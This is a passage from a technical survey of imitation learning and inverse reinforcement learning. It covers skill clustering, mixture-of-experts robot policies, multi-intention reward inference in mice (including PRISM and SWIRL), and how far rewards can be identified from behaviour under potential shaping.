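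These are all single-step errors. Šošić and colleagues did not let the learned policy control the agent, so their tests do not show whether its mistakes would compound, as they can in behaviour cloning.

### Clustering time steps

A partition of states gives each state one controller, regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose the expert in the corridor fetches coffee from cell 4 and carries it back to cell 1. In cell 2, the expert steps right on the way there and left on the way back. A single controller for that cell learns to go each way half the time, which matches neither journey. To fix this, the designer can add "holding a cup" to the state, or the method can cluster time steps instead of states. The steps towards the machine and back then belong to different skills, even where they pass through the same cells.

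Research on options takes this second approach. An option is a policy for part of a task, which runs for several steps until a stopping condition ends it. The framework dates from 1999, according to *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026). In 2019, CompILE divided demonstrations into skills that can be combined, and in 2020 Lynch and colleagues found reusable movements in recordings of people freely operating a robot. These methods recover skills, whereas Sheng and colleagues infer a reward for each segment.

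*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) finds skills in two passes. Rough task labels guide a coarse first division of the demonstrations. A second model then refines the boundaries, and repeated clustering makes them consistent. The method also learns a policy for choosing skills and a rule for when each skill should stop. It achieved high success rates in a simulated kitchen and outperformed standard hierarchical imitation methods. Because those methods also divide behaviour into parts, the comparison is better evidence for how this method finds and uses skills than for the general value of dividing behaviour.

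*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) also gives each time step one of K labels, but then compresses the label sequences into a grammar. For example, if "reach, grasp, lift" recurs often, the grammar can represent it as one larger skill. The method can use labels from any segmentation method, so the quality of the grammar depends on the quality of those labels.

### Clustering actions

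People often do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that minimises squared error learns the average and steers straight at it. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by clustering the actions. It uses k-means to find k typical actions, then represents each recorded action as the nearest typical one plus a small correction. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes the last few observations and predicts a probability and a correction for each cluster. The robot samples a cluster according to these probabilities and performs its typical action with the predicted correction added.

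The Behavior Transformer pushed both blocks into place in 71% of runs of a simulated task, while none of the six methods it was compared with did so in any run. In a simulated kitchen, after training on 566 human demonstrations, it completed four tasks in 44% of runs, compared with 24% for the next best method. In a driving task where half the demonstrations went left and half went right, it reached the goal in 98% of runs and used both routes, while another method reached the goal every time but always turned right.

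Shafiullah and colleagues changed the method's parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives each variant's performance as a share of the full method's.

| Change | Driving | Block pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Evenly spaced bins instead of clusters | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| No corrections | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Simpler network instead of a transformer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |

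Performance in block pushing depended heavily on having separate options to choose from. But evenly spaced bins kept at least 90% of the performance in every task, so most of the benefit came from dividing the actions at all, and clustering them added a little more. In block pushing and the kitchen, replacing the transformer reduced performance even more than removing the clusters did.

The designer also has to choose k, which was between 24 and 64 in these three tasks. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) points out that too small a k puts different ways of acting into one cluster, while too large a k splits one way of acting across several. K-means may also miss important patterns if each action has many dimensions, as when a single action is a whole series of robot movements.

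### Clustering observations

Mixture-of-experts networks are the current models most similar to a state partition. They contain several subnetworks and a router that chooses among them for each input. The "experts" are the subnetworks and are unrelated to the expert who gives the demonstrations.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, cluster a robot's observations, which consist of camera images, an instruction and the position of its arm. A router selects one subnetwork to act at a time, and each subnetwork trains mainly on the observations assigned to it. The router learns to give each subnetwork observations that it handles well or that the others neglect. Unlike a local controller, which has a single distribution over actions, each subnetwork is a complete policy that can respond to details within its region.

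A real robot arm was trained on about 24 hours of demonstrations of nine tasks, such as folding a towel and pouring a drink, and attempted each one ten times in testing. The baseline was diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise.

| Method | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 47 |
| With ordinary mixture-of-experts layers | 52 |
| With subnetworks assigned by task | 63 |
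| With learned clusters of observations | 77 |

The small gain from ordinary mixture-of-experts layers suggests that extra subnetworks alone don't explain the improvement. The learned clusters also did better than a manual division by task, and they spanned different tasks. One subnetwork mostly moved the gripper at the start of a task and withdrew it at the end, regardless of the task. On three of the tasks, the best single subnetwork succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 87% for all the subnetworks together.

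The result depends on β, a parameter that controls how strongly the subnetworks must together cover all the observations. In simulation, the success rate was 76% with β = 0.01, but 59% with β = 0.1 and 23% with β = 0.001. At the lowest setting, the router gave the hardest observations almost no weight for any subnetwork, so none learned to handle those parts of the task. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest adjusting β automatically during training.

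*Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (Hao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) mixes several skills at each time step. During training, a Dirichlet prior keeps the skill weights close to those of the previous step, so they change slowly and form phases. When the robot acts, a router calculates the weights from the current state alone.

On six simulated two-armed tasks, Hao and colleagues' method succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 29% for diffusion policy and 44% for another mixture-of-experts method. On four tasks that required close coordination, it reached only 18%, compared with 16% for the other mixture and 17% for a much larger model. Its skills corresponded to the left and right arms and to phases such as picking up, moving and placing. Hao and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much the slowly changing weights contribute.

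*LAR-MoE* (2026) trained a robot to grasp and hold back a section of bowel during surgery, without labelling the phases. In one randomly chosen run on real tissue outside the body, the active subnetworks divided the task much as a surgeon did. But different subnetworks handled the approach and the grasp on real tissue than on an artificial model, probably because the tissue and the model looked different. The clusters can therefore depend on appearance even when the task is the same.

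*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly criticises routers that learn only from data, because they group inputs by similarity inside the network and these groups may not match any meaningful skill. The paper's router instead chooses subnetworks using verbal descriptions of skills. Its clusters are easier to interpret, but they reflect skills that people can already name instead of divisions discovered in the expert's behaviour.

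## Can the clusters stand for goals?

The clustered local-policy model needs three controllers for the coffee corridor: "right" for cells 1 to 3, "stay" for cell 4 and "left" for cells 5 and 6. A single goal, the coffee in cell 4, explains all three. If each cluster has its own reward function instead of its own distribution over actions, the behaviour in a cluster can vary as long as it serves the same goal. A robot can also use the reward to make a new plan when someone locks a door.

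In return, the method needs a behavioural model and has to plan for every reward it considers.

### Grouping demonstrations by reward

People often do similar things for different reasons. A driver may be heading safely to the shop one day and rushing to a meeting the next. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, set out to sort recordings of behaviour by the aims behind them, for example to tell travellers in a train station from people who have come to meet someone. The recordings carry no labels, so the method has to find the groups and their rewards together. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two:

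1. Start with K random reward functions and a guess ρⱼ at the share of demonstrations that belong to each cluster j.
2. For each demonstration i, calculate the probability that it belongs to cluster j: zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ · Π πⱼ(a | s). The product runs over the steps of the demonstration, and πⱼ is the noisy policy for reward j.
3. Set each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all demonstrations. Then infer the reward of each cluster again by IRL, counting demonstration i with weight zᵢⱼ.
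4. Repeat from step 2.

Step 2 is the same comparison that the robot made between two possible goals in the corridor, with the shares as the prior. When a new demonstration arrives, the method calculates each cluster's probability, averages the reward functions weighted by these probabilities, and plans for the average.

The researcher has to choose the number of groups, K. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim removed this requirement by using the Chinese restaurant process, in which each demonstration joins an existing group or starts a new one with its own reward function. They tested both methods on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. The middle column of the table shows how much reward a driver would lose, measured by that driver's true reward function, by following the policy for the inferred one.

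| Method | Reward lost | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each demonstration | 0.52 | none |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct number of clusters. It found only 2.2 on average, so it must sometimes have grouped drivers with different aims together. Even with room for six clusters, it lost more than a method that did no clustering. In a related test on a grid, Choi and Kim attribute EM's erratic results to its tendency to settle on a poor local solution.

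Both methods assume that the aim stays the same throughout a demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) gives the counterexample of a driver who is taking the highway to a food centre for lunch and switches to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. No single reward function is consistent with the whole trip.

### A subgoal for every action

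Michini and How's 2012 model, Bayesian nonparametric IRL, already let the expert's goal change at every step. Šošić and colleagues describe it in their 2018 paper on subgoals. Each observed action has a subgoal, which is a reward of C at one state and zero everywhere else. The model assumes that the expert chooses actions noisily, as in Bayesian IRL, using the Q-values for the current subgoal. A Chinese restaurant process groups the actions, so many can share a subgoal and the number of subgoals isn't fixed in advance.

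Each reward is restricted to a single state, but the model can combine any number of them. This restriction keeps the computation manageable, because a planner can work out the best policy for each candidate state in advance. Michini and How suggest limiting the candidates to states that the expert visited.

This model can handle an expert who fetches coffee from cell 4 and carries it back to cell 1. It can explain the expert's move to the right in cell 2 by a subgoal in cell 4, and the later move to the left by a subgoal in cell 1. A single reward for each cell can explain both moves only if the two directions happen to be equally good or one move was a mistake.

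But the model cannot predict what the expert would do somewhere new, because the Chinese restaurant process does not take location into account. If the model has assigned 12 actions to the subgoal in cell 4 and 4 actions to the one in cell 1, then for an action in any unvisited cell, the subgoal in cell 4 is three times as likely as the one in cell 1, however close the unvisited cell is to either.

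Michini and colleagues later added a procedure that puts the subgoals in the order the expert reached them. The procedure requires the timing of the actions, cannot combine demonstrations that follow different schedules, and makes sense only if the expert reached the subgoals or came close to them.

Ignoring the context also makes the groups sensitive to noise. If an expert who is walking right takes one stray step to the left, the model may assign that step to a new subgoal, even though the steps before and after it suggest a slip.

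### Artefacts of noisy choice

Šošić and colleagues found further problems in the noisy-choice formula itself. One is that its predictions depend on the size of the reward. In the earlier example, where the reward was 1, an expert in cell 4 who wants the coffee there stays with probability 0.55. With a reward of 2, all the Q-values double and the probability rises to 0.75. With a reward of 10, it is above 0.999. The task is no easier and the best policy is the same, but the model now treats the expert as far more reliable. The researcher therefore has to readjust the reliability parameter (α earlier, β in this paper) whenever the size of the reward changes, and has no reference point in the model for doing so.

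Contrary to what Šošić and colleagues suggest, adding a constant reward in every state does not cause similar trouble. The constant raises the Q-values of all actions equally and cancels out of the formula, so only the scale matters.

The other artefact affects where the subgoals appear. Suppose the corridor has no "stay" action, and an expert who steps right in cell 6 hits the end wall and stays there. If the goal is cell 6, the expert can collect the reward at every step by pushing against the wall. If the goal is cell 5, the expert has to step out and back, collecting the reward only every other step. The Q-values are therefore larger and further apart when the goal is cell 6. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a step right in cell 3 has probability 0.80 if the goal is cell 6 but only 0.69 if it is cell 5. Ten such steps would favour cell 6 by about 4 to 1, although both goals call for the same action.

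On a grid, this effect produces spurious subgoals along the borders and in the corners. They can also appear in other places that are hard to leave or avoid, such as a narrow passage. Discounting also favors subgoals close to where the demonstration ends, even if the recording stopped before the expert reached the goal.

The repair is to rescale the Q-values in each state:

Q•(s, a) = (Q*(s, a) − lowest Q* in s) / (highest Q* in s − lowest Q* in s)

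The best action now always scores 1 and the worst 0. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q•(s, a)), so with β = log 9 the best action is nine times as likely as the worst in every state. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change these probabilities. In the corridor without a "stay" action, a step right in cell 3 now has probability 0.9 whether the goal is cell 4, 5 or 6. The probabilities should be equal, because the step is evidence only that the goal lies somewhere to the right. In tests on a grid, the inferred goals spread along the continuation of the expert's path instead of collecting at the borders, though Šošić and colleagues claim only to have reduced the artefacts.

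The repair loses some information about how much the expert cares about each choice. In the original formula, an expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. After rescaling, the worst action is just as unlikely in a state where it does almost no harm as in a state where it is disastrous.

### Linking states by travel time and actions by time

To predict behaviour in new places, Šošić and colleagues replaced the ordinary Chinese restaurant process with the distance-dependent version they had used in their clustered local-policy model. The spatial version of the new model gives each state one subgoal and links states a short travel time apart.

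The sampler still uses a likelihood ratio L to decide whether to merge two clusters, but it now averages over possible subgoals instead of possible controllers. Suppose all six cells of the original corridor are equally plausible subgoals and the expert rarely makes mistakes. Four steps right in cell 3 fit three of the six subgoals (cells 4, 5 and 6). Four decisions to stay in cell 4 fit only cell 4, which is also the only subgoal that fits both sets of actions. The ratio is therefore roughly

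L = (1/6) / (3/6 × 1/6) = 2

With local controllers, L for these two cells was 1/14, which kept them in separate clusters. Four leftward steps in cell 5 are consistent with four subgoals, so cell 5 can join the same cluster with L = (1/6) / (1/6 × 4/6) = 1.5. The whole corridor can become one cluster with one goal.

The temporal version assigns a subgoal to each recorded action instead of each state, and links actions that are close in time. It therefore favours explanations in which the expert keeps the same subgoal for a while, but still allows the expert to act differently when returning to the same state.

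An expert who has a fixed reward and knows the environment has no reason to act differently on returning to a state. The spatial version covers this case and, with one subgoal for every state, can reproduce any optimal policy. If the expert does act differently the second time, and not by mistake, either the aim has changed or the decision depends on something the recorded state leaves out. The coffee carrier appears to change aim after reaching cell 4, unless the state records whether the cup is full. So the number of aims a method attributes to an expert depends partly on how the researcher describes the state.

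### Tests of the subgoal model

Šošić and colleagues tested the spatial version on random environments with 100 states and 10 actions. The simulated expert took the best action 90% of the time, and each demonstration lasted 10 steps. When only a few states carried a reward, the subgoal methods did much better than the others with very little data, because a few subgoals were enough to describe the task. When many states carried a reward, Michini and How's model did much worse. Assigning each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated action after inference helped, but accounting for distance during inference helped more. The spatial version outperformed every other method even with many rewards, although subgoals no longer described the task compactly.

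The test also included the clustered local-policy model, so it directly compared clusters with goals to clusters with rules. The local-policy model lost a good deal of reward with few demonstrations but became accurate with many. The spatial subgoal model learned quickly and was also accurate with plenty of data. Because the simulated expert was pursuing a reward, the test shows that assuming goals helps to predict an expert who has them, but not whether a given expert has them.

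Šošić and colleagues also recorded demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand. In one task, the arm passed a series of targets and returned to its starting point. Methods with a single reward for each state fail on this kind of loop. From four demonstrations on a map of 432 squares, the spatial version recovered the loop and divided it into recognisable parts. Its predictions were uncertain in the middle of the map, where it had no data.

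Šošić and colleagues tested the temporal version on eight recordings, including some in which the arm crossed its own path. Compared with Michini and How's model, it reduced the distance between the inferred and correct subgoals by more than 70% on average, and in most recordings the typical error was about one map square (1 cm). The researchers chose the "correct" subgoals themselves by dividing each recording by hand and placing a subgoal at the end of each segment, so the 70% figure measures agreement with a human interpretation of the movement. They acknowledge that this interpretation is somewhat subjective around the moments when the subgoal changes, which is also where the errors were largest.

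The model's uncertainty can guide the choice of further demonstrations. In 200 simulated runs, it learned faster from demonstrations in the states where its predictions were least certain than from demonstrations in random states. The current model requires a limited number of discrete states and actions, however, because it has to plan for every candidate subgoal.

### Intentions that switch

Later methods let each intention have a full reward function instead of one goal state, and they model when one intention replaces another. Much of this work concerns animals, which cannot report what they are trying to do.

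In 2022 Ashwood and colleagues introduced dynamic IRL, which blends a few reward maps in proportions that change over time:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ wₖ(t) · uₖ(s)

Here uₖ is a reward map, such as one with a peak at a source of water, and wₖ(t) is its weight at time t. The weights change smoothly, so the pull of the water can fade while the pull of the nest grows. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, object that people and animals seem to switch between distinct strategies instead of blending them. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, point out that the method also needs demonstrations that are very similar to each other, or sorted into similar groups beforehand.

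Zhu and colleagues' own method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, models the animal as having one intention at a time. The probability of each possible next intention depends only on the present one. If the intention to find water has a 95% chance of continuing at each step, it lasts 20 steps on average, no matter how much the animal has drunk. The method uses EM, alternating between dividing the demonstrations into intentions and inferring a reward for each.

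Zhu and colleagues tested their method on recordings of mice moving freely through a labyrinth with 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends), published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021. Two groups of ten mice explored the labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. One group had restricted access to water, which was available at a single place in the labyrinth. The method predicted both groups' behavior better than dynamic IRL did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions change in steps. But in a simulated test, their method predicted better even when both methods had only one intention, so no switching was possible. In that test, at least, part of the advantage came from a better way of inferring the reward.

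SWIRL (switching IRL), the method of Ke and colleagues, lets the next intention depend on where the animal is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water is likely to turn to something else, while one that has been away for some time may be thirsty again. The reward can also depend on the last few states, so a mouse may prefer places it has not just visited. Ke and colleagues found that models with this memory described animal behaviour better than models without it. However, SWIRL treats every possible sequence of recent states as a separate state, so remembering two states in a labyrinth of 127 nodes already requires 127² = 16,129 states.

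### PRISM

Sheng and colleagues published PRISM, the Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model, in May 2026. It replaces both the table of probabilities and the fixed memory with a recurrent neural network. At each step, the network combines the current state and action with a running summary of the demonstration so far, then gives each intention k a weight fₖ. The weights add up to 1. Since the summary can build up over many steps, it can in principle represent something like growing thirst.

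The weights are combined with how well each intention explains the observed action:

P(intention k at step t) = fₖ · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the network gives "water" a weight of 0.7 and "home" a weight of 0.3. The mouse then makes a turn that has probability 0.1 if it wants water and 0.8 if it is going home. Multiplying each weight by its matching probability gives 0.07 and 0.24, so the probability of "home" is now 0.24/(0.07 + 0.24), or 77%.

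Fitting the model alternates between the assignments, the network and the rewards:

1. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each intention at every step.
2. Train the network to reproduce these probabilities from the history. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for abrupt changes.
3. Infer the reward for each intention from all the steps, weighting each step by the probability of that intention.
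4. Repeat until the results settle.

Step 3 is fast because, under noisy choice, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between the actions' Q-values, so the rewards can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Sheng and colleagues prove that the network and the rewards can be updated separately without approximation. On the labyrinth, the method took about 140 rounds, or five minutes on a laptop graphics card.

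Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated expert that becomes frustrated. The expert walks towards a goal on a 5-by-5 grid, and each barrier it meets raises its chance of giving up and turning back by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM predicted the expert's actions better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning and three methods with a single reward. Their figures show that PRISM's rewards were the most accurate for only one of the two intentions, although they describe them as the most accurate for both. PRISM had an error of 5.60 for the intention to turn back, compared with 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for the best-known single reward from the same family. That single reward was more accurate than PRISM for the intention to reach the goal (2.06 against 2.40).

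For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the ten mice with restricted water. PRISM with three intentions reached a log-likelihood of −0.65 on trajectories kept out of training, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. Sheng and colleagues call the three intentions "water", "home" and "explore". The best actions lead to the water under the first, lead to the entrance under the second, and have no clear destination under the third. SWIRL had found similar modes.

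The researchers also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. An image network and a clustering algorithm reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that they recognised as approaching or withdrawing, grasping, carrying, and idling. The divisions were consistent across different objects and surroundings, and nobody had labelled the phases in advance.

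### Are the intentions real?

PRISM produces several numbered reward functions, and researchers give them names such as "water" after seeing where the corresponding policies lead. Two groups chose different names for much the same behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found an intention that took water-restricted mice out to the entrance, where they stayed, and called it "tired". Sheng and colleagues called a similar one "home". A tired mouse and a mouse that feels safer near the entrance could take the same path, so the recordings of where the mice went do not show which description is right.

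The researchers also choose the number of intentions. For the mice with restricted water, Zhu and colleagues settled on two, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Sheng and colleagues used three for mice in the same experiment, partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL. They also argue that the improvement levels off from four intentions onwards. This is how PRISM's log-likelihood on unseen data changed with the number of intentions:

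| Intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

In the labyrinth, the gains from adding intentions shrink after three but do not stop. For the robot arm, they remain substantial up to six. Sheng and colleagues reported four phases because with five or more, the segments became too short to interpret. This is a reasonable way to produce a useful description, but the phases are easy to name partly because the researchers chose a number that made them so. Zhu and colleagues openly treat the number of intentions as the researcher's choice of how abstract the description should be. In a separate experiment where mice chose between two water spouts, their criterion supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because the result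 made more biological sense.

The design of the network also matters. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a model with three intentions predicted the mice's behavior no better than a model with one.

PRISM's likelihoods may also overstate how well it predicts. In the labyrinth and the simulated grid, the network's input at each step includes the action the model is supposed to predict. If the mouse always turns left under one intention and always turns right under another, a network given a left turn as input can put all the weight on the first intention, and the model then appears to have predicted the turn with certainty. With more intentions, the model can match more actions in this way. Sheng and colleagues do not state how they calculated the likelihood on unseen data. If they used these weights directly, this could account for some of PRISM's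 lead over SWIRL and some of the steady rise in the table.

Even a fair improvement in prediction would not show that the clusters are goals. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning and PRISM, the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Take any policy π that gives every action at least some probability, and set

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · max over b of log π(b | s′)

The Q-values for this reward are exactly log π(a | s), so an expert who chooses noisily with β = 1 will follow π. Every such policy therefore has a reward that reproduces it, including policies that serve no purpose. A model with three rewards can fit the mice exactly as well as a model with three arbitrary policies. The subgoal model of Šošić and colleagues is easier to prove wrong, because each of its clusters has to fit a single destination. Accurate predictions from a few destinations, in places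 the expert has not yet been, are better evidence of goals than a good fit from unrestricted rewards.

Agreement between methods provides limited support if the methods share assumptions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports that its reward maps for the labyrinth closely match maps from earlier work, which it treats as the ground truth. But the paper also took its division of the mice's behaviour into tasks from that work, so the two sets of maps are not independent.

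Researchers could separate goals from rules by moving the water, like the coffee machine in the corridor, and seeing whether mice that have found it again head for the new place. Zhu and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing the two groups. The mice with unrestricted water showed an "exploring" intention where the other group showed a "thirsty" one, as one would expect if the inferred rewards reflect thirst. However, the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, and a purely descriptive model would also have found different rules for mice that behaved differently.

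Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain measurements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, in freely moving mice given no explicit reward. The average inferred reward correlated at around 0.3 with average dopamine activity in part of the striatum, where dopamine carries signals related to reward. The inference used only behaviour, so the correlation suggests that the inferred reward reflects something in the animal. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine also varies for reasons other than reward.

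## How much of the reward can a rational expert's behaviour reveal?

Suppose the expert never makes a mistake, the demonstrations are unlimited, and the learner knows exactly how the corridor works and how heavily the expert discounts the future. The learner can then find out the expert's whole policy, but not the reward behind it, because several rewards remain possible. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

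In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace this problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour.

In the corridor, a reward of zero everywhere still fits the expert's behaviour. So does any positive reward in cell 4 alone, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. A reward of 1 for the expert's usual action in each cell and 0 for every other action also makes the expert's policy optimal, even though this reward does not depend on coffee.

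### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of solutions comes from potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The expert now gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change does not alter the best policies, whatever the potentials are.

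For example, suppose cell 6 has a potential of 10 and every other cell has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, stepping from cell 5 into cell 6 now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in cell 6 earns 9 − 10 = −1 per step, and stepping back out earns −10. The table compares three routes for an expert who starts in cell 5.

| Route from cell 5 | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| straight to the coffee | 9 | 9 |
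| into cell 6, then back to the coffee | 7.29 | 9 − 9 + 7.29 = 7.29 |
| into cell 6 to stay | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

The totals agree because whatever the expert gains by entering a state, it loses by leaving or staying. Over a whole run, only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route. But someone who read R′ as a list of the expert's wishes would conclude that entering cell 6 is nine times as attractive as a step spent at the coffee machine.

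The correction term in AIRL, γh(s′) − h(s), has the same form as the shaping term, so AIRL can capture the shaping there instead of in the reward.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

How much ambiguity remains about the reward depends on how the expert chooses actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this ambiguity for the three most common behavioural models. The first expert is optimal, the second follows the noisy Boltzmann rule of Bayesian IRL, and the third, a maximum causal entropy expert, maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. The bonus makes this third expert avoid plans that need every step to go right, like a traveller who takes a slow direct train instead of risking a tight connection.

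An optimal expert reveals the least about the reward. A learner can pick any value function and find rewards to match, as long as the expert's actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by some amount, which the data doesn't show.

A noisy expert's choices do show how much better one action is than another. In the earlier example, the noisy expert in cell 4 stayed with probability 0.55 and stepped left with probability 0.22. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.9, which is the difference between the two Q-values, 10 and 9.1. A perfect expert would always stay, which shows only that staying is best. If the learner knows how noisy the expert is, it can also determine the scale of the reward. Otherwise it can't distinguish a large reward with a lot of noise from a small reward with little noise.

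For both kinds of noisy expert, Skalse and Abate prove that two changes to the reward cannot be detected from behaviour. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a step on a slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.8. A reward of 1 for each successful step averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 4 for each slip, so the expert behaves the same under either reward. Outcomes that never happen do not affect the average, so their rewards can be anything.

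Cao and colleagues count what is left when the reward depends on the state and the action. The corridor has 6 cells and 3 actions, so the reward consists of 18 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 12, since the three probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves 6 free numbers, one per cell, which are the values of the cells. For a maximum causal entropy expert with a bonus of strength λ, every choice of value function v gives exactly one reward that fits:

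R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. Behaviour in a fixed environment still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in places the expert never goes.

### Which uses the ambiguity harms

Some uses of a reward require less information about it than others, so Skalse and Abate ask whether two rewards that are equally consistent with the data would lead to the same result in a given use.

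| Assumed expert | Finds a best policy in the same environment | Ranks all policies correctly there |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | yes | usually not |
| Boltzmann | yes | yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | yes | yes |

The first "yes" requires demonstrations that show every optimal action. If two actions are equally good and the expert always takes the same one, the learner may wrongly conclude that the other is worse.

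The ranking of the other plans matters when the best plan is unavailable. Suppose the expert also likes the armchair in cell 3, which has a reward of 0.3. The expert still goes to the coffee, so the policy does not change. A learner that assumes optimality might miss the armchair and instead infer a reward of 0.5 in cell 5, which fits the expert's behaviour equally well. If a robot using that inferred reward has to wait in either cell 3 or cell 5, it chooses cell 5, where the expert gets no reward.

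None of this matters much to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. Skalse and Abate are mainly interested in understanding what a person wants, which requires the learner to find the right reward, not just a convenient one.

### A reward that works until the corridor changes

The guarantees in the table also assume that the environment doesn't change. Suppose the learner stores the earlier shaped reward by action, so that "step right in cell 5" earns 9. This is harmless in the original corridor, because the step always leads into cell 6, where the robot has to give the 9 back.

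Now the door between cells 5 and 6 jams. A robot that tries to step right from cell 5 stays where it is and earns 9 each time. Pushing against the door forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, compared with 9 for going to the coffee. The robot would even leave the coffee machine to push against the door, though it behaved perfectly before the door jammed.

Storing rewards by transition solves this problem, because a push that leads nowhere then earns 0. But the data do not constrain the reward for moving directly from cell 1 to cell 6, because nobody could make that move during the demonstrations. The learner might have set that reward to −100. If builders then lock the door between cells 3 and 4 and open a passage from cell 1 to cell 6, the robot will not take the only route to the coffee.

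Skalse and Abate find that a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new environment under any of the three behavioural models. This weakens the main argument for learning a reward instead of a policy, because for the reward to transfer, the learner must have found the right one among all those that fit the expert's behaviour.

### Watching the same aims under different conditions

Assuming more about the reward reduces the ambiguity. In the corridor, if the reward depends only on the cell, a single maximum causal entropy expert is enough to identify it up to an added constant. How often the expert steps right in cell 3 instead of staying shows how much more valuable cell 4 is than cell 3. The same comparison in every cell gives all the differences in value, and the reward follows from these. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour, so no amount of watching can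 reveal the constant. The assumption has to be true, though, and it is false if the expert dislikes walking, because the reward then depends on the action too.

Another way is to watch experts who share a reward but face different conditions. Suppose a less patient expert, with a discount factor of 0.8, stands in cell 5. Under the shaped reward R′, stepping into cell 6 and staying there is worth 9 − 4 = 5, while going to the coffee is worth 4, so R′ predicts that this expert will turn away from the coffee. The original reward predicts that both experts will go to it. R′ fits the patient expert only because the shaping uses that expert's discount factor, so seeing the impatient expert go to the coffee would rule out R′.

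Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts determine the reward up to a constant, provided that their situations differ enough. The exact condition concerns any pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action. At least one of the two functions must be constant. Otherwise some shaping of the reward would look the same to both experts.

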